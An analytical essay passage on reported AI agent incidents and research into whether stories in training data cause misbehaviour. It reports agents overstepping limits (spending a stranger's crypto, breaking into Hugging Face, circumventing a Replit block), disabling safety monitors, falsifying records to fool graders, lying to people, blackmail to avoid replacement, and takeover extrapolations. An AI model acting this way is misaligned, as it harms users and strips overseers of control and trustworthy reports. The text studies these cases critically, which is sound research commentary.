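Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans* reports that by May 2026 a METR database held 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* reports that OpenAI's public list had reached 19 incidents by mid-October. In one, a model found the details of a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it, reasoning that the funds were probably abandoned or would be stolen anyway. NDTV's *OpenAI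 Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* covers two October cases in which OpenAI does not know whether the agents were overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring.

A list of incidents can't show how common they are. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* notes that OpenAI gave this warning when it published an earlier batch. To calculate a rate, we also need to know how many times agents could have misbehaved but didn't.

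Two sources give totals from which a rate can be calculated, and the rates differ greatly. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that Anthropic found its first three incidents by scanning 141,000 test transcripts. That is about one incident for every 47,000 transcripts, though the scan relied on AI and missed a fourth incident. At AISI, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five. Both figures may be accurate. An agent without internet access can't attack anyone online, so the rate depends heavily on how many runs offered an opportunity and a reason to take it.

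### Compared with the films

In the films, a machine usually turns on people to save itself, as Skynet and HAL do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and many of them risked their own runs to help the others. One agent asked another whether it would accept "permadeath", and the second agreed to an experiment that would probably ruin its chances. The blackmail study is much closer to the usual plot, but the researchers had supplied the threat of replacement.

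Skynet is also a single mind that commands an army, whereas the agents at Hugging Face were separate. They found each other, divided the work, argued over it and apologised for false alarms. This bears out the general fear that machines might conspire, and it surprised even specialists. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that she had expected to find that a few agents had broken out separately, and that she was also wrong about their motive.

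Deception is harder to score because the films differ. Terminators attack openly, whereas HAL lies to the crew and the robot in *Ex Machina* tricks a man into releasing her. The agents at Hugging Face worked hard to falsify the record of their actions, but they were trying to deceive a marking program and rarely seemed concerned with deceiving people. They discussed their plans in messages that investigators could later read. AISI's agent matches the films much more closely, since it lied to a person and, when challenged, concealed what it had done.

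The films differ most from the real cases in how much harm the AI does. Agents broke into companies, read private data and wasted people's time. No one has reported a death in any of these cases, and none of the agents tried to start a war.

Anyone who wants to show that the films were right can find matches if they have enough films to choose from. Machines have now escaped, conspired and lied, as they do in films. The sacrifices at Hugging Face may seem not to fit, but *Terminator 2* ends with a machine choosing destruction to protect people. The agents called themselves a "collective", as the Borg do in *Star Trek*. People use the same method to find Nero in a Japanese comic, and they could have used it to find matches in July whatever the agents had done.

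A fair comparison would fix the list of expectations before the incident and count the expectations that failed. It would also include the agents that met an impossible task and gave up, which don't make the news because they make dull stories. Counted this way, the incidents support the broad idea that a capable machine may break rules and work with other machines to do it, but they give little support to the idea that it will do so out of hatred or a wish to survive. Norbert Wiener's literal-minded machine is a closer match than any film about robots, since the agents broke into a company for a test score.

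### From these systems to later ones

The incidents are strong evidence about the models involved. Using them to predict what more capable systems will do requires further assumptions, starting with the assumption that whatever caused the behaviour will still be present in those systems.

Nobody has established the cause. Financiarul quotes a hypothesis from Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating because the scoring program failed to detect it. One of OpenAI's later cases fits this hypothesis. A model got round a block on a government website to download data about hospital beds, and the AI that graded its work marked some of the answers correct without consistently flagging the workaround. If Bengio is right, better scoring might remove much of the problem. But the problem could get worse as models improve if developers can't tell honest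 success from clever cheating.

The circumstances may change as well. Most of these agents were taking hacking tests, often with impossible tasks or their safety filters off. Developers have since tightened their controls, so similar agents may do less damage next year. But businesses are giving agents access to email, money and code, which creates opportunities for damage that the tests did not include.

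Cotra thinks the attack is more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, when single agents tampered with the tests they had to pass, to a full takeover by AI. In a bold extrapolation, she expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to run a hidden operation inside an AI company, and she thinks such an operation could plausibly grow to control the company and then much else.

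The change Cotra describes is real, and she saw the evidence first-hand. But we have no scale for measuring how far cheating is from takeover, and two points would not establish a trend even if we did. METR's measurements of ability can't serve as that scale, because willingness to deceive people does not have to grow with ability. Summerfield and colleagues make this point and recommend testing ability and inclination separately. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested more simply that the system is just trying very hard to complete its task and finds that hiding information helps. That is probably a better description of what happened in July, but it is not very reassuring, because a more capable system could try just as hard and be much harder to stop.

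Good behaviour is also limited evidence. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. Kutasov and colleagues found that in situations unlike its training, it still misbehaved far more often than some later models did. The test was no longer a good guide to how the model behaved elsewhere.

Models may also behave well in tests because they can recognise them. Summerfield and colleagues discuss an experiment in which models could tell transcripts of tests from those of ordinary use. They object to calling this "awareness", since a program can sort photographs taken indoors from those taken outdoors without knowing where its own computer is. They are right about the word, but tests can still mislead us if a model's behaviour depends on features that tests have and ordinary use lacks.

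Suppose, to use invented figures, that there is a 10% chance that a model is the kind that misbehaves whenever it fails to recognise a test, and that it fails to recognise one test in a hundred. Such a model would get through 300 independent tests without misbehaving only about 5% of the time, while a trustworthy model always would. A clean record would therefore lower the probability from 10% to about 0.5%, which is good reason for confidence. If the next model recognises every test, a clean record is equally likely whether or not the model is trustworthy, so the probability stays at 10%.

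## Stories as a cause of AI behaviour

When a language model blackmails an executive in a fictional office scenario, it may be imitating the AIs in stories from its training data. If so, stories about hostile machines help produce the behaviour they describe, even if their authors knew nothing about AI. This hypothesis is called *self-fulfilling misalignment*. Researchers can test it, unlike a prophecy, by changing a model's training data and checking whether its behaviour changes.

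### How a plot could become a habit

Suppose the training text includes a story in which a ship's computer learns that the crew plan to disconnect it. To predict the next sentence, a model has to learn what computers in such stories usually do, and they seldom comply. After training on enough of these stories, the model gives resistance a high probability, though at this stage it has only learned how computers behave in stories.

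Developers then train the model to act as a helpful assistant, but they can't train it on every situation it will meet. If they train it mostly on conversations, and someone later puts it in charge of a company's email, that training may give it little guidance. It may then fall back on the earlier pattern and continue the emails as it would continue a story about an AI. For example, an email announcing that the AI will be shut down at five o'clock closely resembles the scene on the ship.

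The hypothesis also covers nonfiction. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who writes as TurnTrout, worried that learning to predict blog posts that forecast bad goals in powerful AI may make a model more likely to adopt those goals. He proposed measuring the effect in existing models, comparing remedies on small ones, and then having an AI company try the best remedies on a large one. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* quotes him as calling the hypothesis still "pretty hypothetical".

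### Three explanations for the blackmail

At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations for the blackmail by the company's Claude 4 models:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
- Training for other purposes, such as programming, had produced it as a side effect.
- The safety training had gaps, and in those gaps Claude fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

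The researchers now think gaps in Claude 4's safety training were largely responsible. The great majority of that training was conversations in which the model had no tools, whereas the blackmail scenario gave it an email account. When the researchers added tool descriptions to their safety exercises, misbehaviour fell faster, even though Claude never needed the tools.

In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to a character called Claude, and that the model expected other AIs to behave worse.

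Their argument against the other two explanations is less complete. They trained a smaller model further and found that its behaviour kept improving, which would be surprising if the training had taught it to misbehave. But they had chosen exercises that target harmlessness. The improvement is good evidence that those exercises don't reward blackmail, but weak evidence about the side effects of learning to program.

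### A hundred novels about well-behaved AI

If Claude was falling back on a bad idea of how AIs act, giving it a better one should help. Kutasov and colleagues had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The researchers trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, and then on ordinary conversations. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained without the stories.

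A larger collection, which combined documents about the constitution with stories, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The documents imitated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts.

Some of the later stories showed an AI with good "mental health", which set boundaries and stayed calm in difficult conversations while a narrator described its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 of these stories to the other documents reduced misbehaviour further, by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the calmness mattered, and they think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

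These results show that fiction can change how a model behaves, but not that hostile fiction caused the blackmail. Similarly, aspirin can relieve a headache that wasn't caused by a lack of aspirin.

The researchers also wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice, and these were a more efficient remedy than the stories. Training on three million tokens of them cut Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three scenarios, including the blackmail, from 22% to about 1%. Since conversations about other people's dilemmas also reduced the misbehaviour, the success of the stories is weak evidence that stories caused it.

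A direct test would be to remove the hostile stories from the training text, train the same model again and repeat the blackmail scenario. Kutasov and colleagues didn't do this, and they write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. Nobody has established that science fiction taught Claude to blackmail people.

Films about robots are also an odd explanation for blackmail. Skynet starts a war and HAL kills astronauts, but most blackmailers in fiction are human, as are those in news reports. A model that continued the emails as if they were a thriller could have learned to blackmail from stories about people.

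### Good AI, bad AI and hardly any AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the training text from the start. They trained four small language models that differed mainly in their training text about AI. For two of the models, the researchers added documents about AIs in difficult situations, which made up about 1% of the text. The AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Both sets included imitation research papers, news articles, passages of science fiction and summaries of film plots.

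They then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a good and a bad action. In one question, inspired by a passage in *AI 2027*, an AI must choose between designing its successor to follow its developers' goals and secretly making it loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles and similar sources, but not those in questions drawn from a textbook on AI safety.

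| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about bad AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary web text plus documents about good AI | 9% | 6% |

The second row is the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, since a model trained on very little text about AI made fewer bad choices. But the filter removed about 9% of the main training text, including general discussion of AI as well as text about evil machines such as HAL, so the experiment can't show whether films, news or warnings from safety researchers made the difference.

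The documents about bad AI had a much smaller effect than the hypothesis might suggest. They raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on questions that closely matched them, and not at all on the others. A model answering at random would make the bad choice 50% of the time, so a score of 51% doesn't suggest a strong preference for misbehaving.

The increase also reversed when Tice and colleagues trained all four models to act as assistants. The model trained on extra documents about bad AI then made fewer bad choices than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train out of a model that has learned what it looks like. Timing also matters, because some models given such documents only near the end of their initial training were still worse after the assistant training.

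The benefit of the documents about good AI was much more robust. After both models had the same assistant training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on these documents made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

### Huckleberry Finn and his AI

Tice and colleagues also tried actual stories about good AI, but these improved the model much less than documents that described how AIs act in dangerous situations. One collection contained more than 5,000 public-domain stories with a friendly AI written in, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a steadfast AI companion. The other contained nearly 29,000 stories about a virtuous being with an invented name.

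One explanation is that a novel is mostly about scenery, plot and other characters, so the model reads very little about the AI. A small model may also be unable to apply what it learns about friendship on a raft to a question about deceiving its developers. Anthropic's stories were more successful, but it used more capable models, and its stories followed a detailed account of how Claude should behave.

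If long stories teach a model little about good AI, they may not teach it much about bad AI either. A one-paragraph summary of *The Terminator* could have more effect than the screenplay, because nearly every sentence in the summary is about what Skynet does.

Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences in these numbers may be due to chance. Their models were also too weak to work as agents. Choosing "deceive the developers" from two options is much easier than deceiving them, and a model that makes that choice may not act on it.

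### OpenAI's larger test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt to get the same effect in a larger model, about the size of the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one version on about 340 million tokens of the documents about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three on mathematics, programming and reasoning, and left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the results.

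On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked in the expected order, with the good-AI version first and the bad-AI version last, but the differences were smaller. Most other tests did not show this order. When the models worked as agents, for example on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating, the three did not differ significantly on average.

The strangest result came from the blackmail scenario. The version trained on documents about good AI behaved best, as the hypothesis predicts, but the version trained on documents about bad AI also behaved better than the one trained on neither. If reading about bad AIs makes a model more likely to blackmail people, the version trained on documents about bad AI should have behaved worst.

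OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made AI misbehaviour more prominent to the model, which may matter more than whether the AIs in them behaved well. The researchers call the results preliminary and say that 340 million tokens may not have been enough. The test also used particular documents, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's results with different ones. But the results make it less likely that a model simply copies whatever it reads about AI.

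### A drop in the ocean

People have told the AI Futures Project to stop publishing scenarios such as *AI 2027* in case an AI reads them and acts them out. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that a model's values depend much more on its later training than on the text it first learns from. For example, Claude seems to share its developer's interest in animal welfare, though most of the people who wrote the text on the internet care less about it.

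The group also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude on fake documents that described it as constantly cheating on its tasks. Claude then cheated more, but even simple further training aimed at its behaviour removed most of the effect. The group adds that one more story about AI would make very little difference.

Tice and colleagues' documents about bad AI contained as much text as about 40,000 novels, assuming 100,000 words (about 130,000 tokens) per novel, and raised the rate of bad choices by at most six points in the main experiment. One extra novel is therefore very unlikely to matter. A famous film is different, because thousands of reviews, jokes and newspaper articles repeat its plot.

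AI Futures Project makes a weaker argument when it says that Claude 4 doesn't really behave like the AIs in science fiction. This was a fair description of ordinary conversations, but Claude 4's blackmail happened in a situation that its later training had barely covered. A reader of the essay similarly objected that an AI in situations outside its later training may fall back on characters it has read about. His example was chatbots that encourage people's delusions, which he compared to Iago.

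Later training can also cause misbehaviour. AI Futures Project describes an AI agent at the software company Replit that was told not to edit an important file but did so anyway, because this was the easiest way to finish its task. When Replit blocked it, the agent wrote a separate program to get round the block, then tried to persuade users to make the change. The group attributes this to training that rewards success, which seems a more plausible explanation than the influence of a film.

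The same is true of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in order to pass a test. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encourages cheating. Stories may therefore help explain the blackmail at Summit Bridge, but they are a poor explanation for the break-in at Hugging Face.

The text a model is trained on might affect whether learning to cheat leads it to behave badly in other ways. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a study by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic in which bad behaviour spread from one kind of task to others. The spread stopped when the researchers trained the model on documents that broke the association between cheating on tasks and being bad. In most training text, people who cheat are bad in other ways too, so a model that learns to cheat may start to act like a villain in general.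 If this is right, ordinary moral tales about people could do as much harm as stories about hostile AI such as *The Terminator*.

### Psalms in the prompt

If text about good behaviour can improve a model, scripture might do so as well. An opinion piece from the Hudson Institute cites working papers by Tim Hwang, who runs the Institute for a Christian Machine Intelligence, as showing that a model's moral reasoning improves when it is given scripture. According to a summary of an interview on CEO Interviews, Hwang gave models psalms before posing the moral dilemmas in a test called VirtueBench, and the models did better.

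Putting a psalm in a prompt affects only that conversation, whereas training changes the model itself. These results therefore don't show how training on scripture would affect a model, and every large model has probably been trained on the Bible many times already.

To attribute any improvement to the psalms, we would also need to know how the models do after reading something else of the same length, such as Marcus Aurelius, a love poem or a plain request to behave well. OpenAI's experiment is a reason for caution, since even documents about AIs behaving badly improved some of its model's scores. Perhaps any text related to right and wrong would help.

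The Hudson Institute piece points out that religious people give more to charity and are less likely to return to crime, while professional ethicists behave no better than their colleagues. But believers also have a congregation, years of practice and a God they expect to answer to, all of which a model with a psalm in its prompt lacks.

Psalms might make a model kinder whether or not God inspired them, so even a large improvement in its behaviour would not be evidence about whether scripture predicts the future.

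### Cause without foresight

Suppose a school textbook misprints the date of a battle as 1415 instead of 1451. A teacher who knows about the misprint can predict that many of her pupils will write 1415 in the exam. The misprint is useful evidence about the pupils' answers, but it isn't evidence about the battle, and it doesn't show that the printer foresaw those answers.

A story about a hostile machine can be evidence about how a model will behave if the forecaster knows that the story was in the training text, that later training did not address some of the model's behaviour, and that models pick up patterns from such stories. Experiments so far suggest that models do pick up these patterns to a modest extent.

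Chen and Bruce W. (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, had an AI read a set of training examples and estimate the probability that a model trained on them would misbehave in various ways. Its forecasts were well above chance, though not yet reliable enough to guide developers in practice. The examples had a narrow flaw and were not films or novels, but the same principle applies, that looking at what a model will be trained on helps predict what it will do.

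A forecast based on the stories in an AI's training data goes out of date when the developers change that data. In one test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an executive in nearly every run. Anthropic then changed its safety training in several ways, including the use of constitution documents and stories, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the same kind of test. Someone who had used *The Terminator* to predict that Claude would fight to avoid being switched off would have been right about Opus 4 but wrong about Opus 4.5.

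The influence of stories on AI also affects what a match between a plot and a real event can prove. Suppose a model resists being switched off in 30% of tests (an invented figure) because it has read many stories in which machines do so. It would resist just as often whether the writers understood machines or made everything up. The likelihood ratio for their insight is therefore 1, so Cameron couldn't cite the model's behaviour as evidence that he was right.

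Testing whether the writers had noticed something true about machines would require a model that was not trained on their stories. If that model also resisted shutdown, the result would support the argument that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay switched on. The filtered model that Tice and colleagues trained still chose the bad option 31% of the time on the article questions. That doesn't settle the matter, because the questions offered the bad option and the training data still included many stories about ambitious people.

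If a model demanded worship because it had learned the role from Revelation, the demand would not be evidence that John foresaw how AI would behave. A preacher might reply that God foresaw the training as well, but the model would make the same demand even if John had foreseen nothing. Developers could test whether the demand came from Revelation by leaving the book out of the next model's training text, though so many other books quote it that removing every passage would be difficult.
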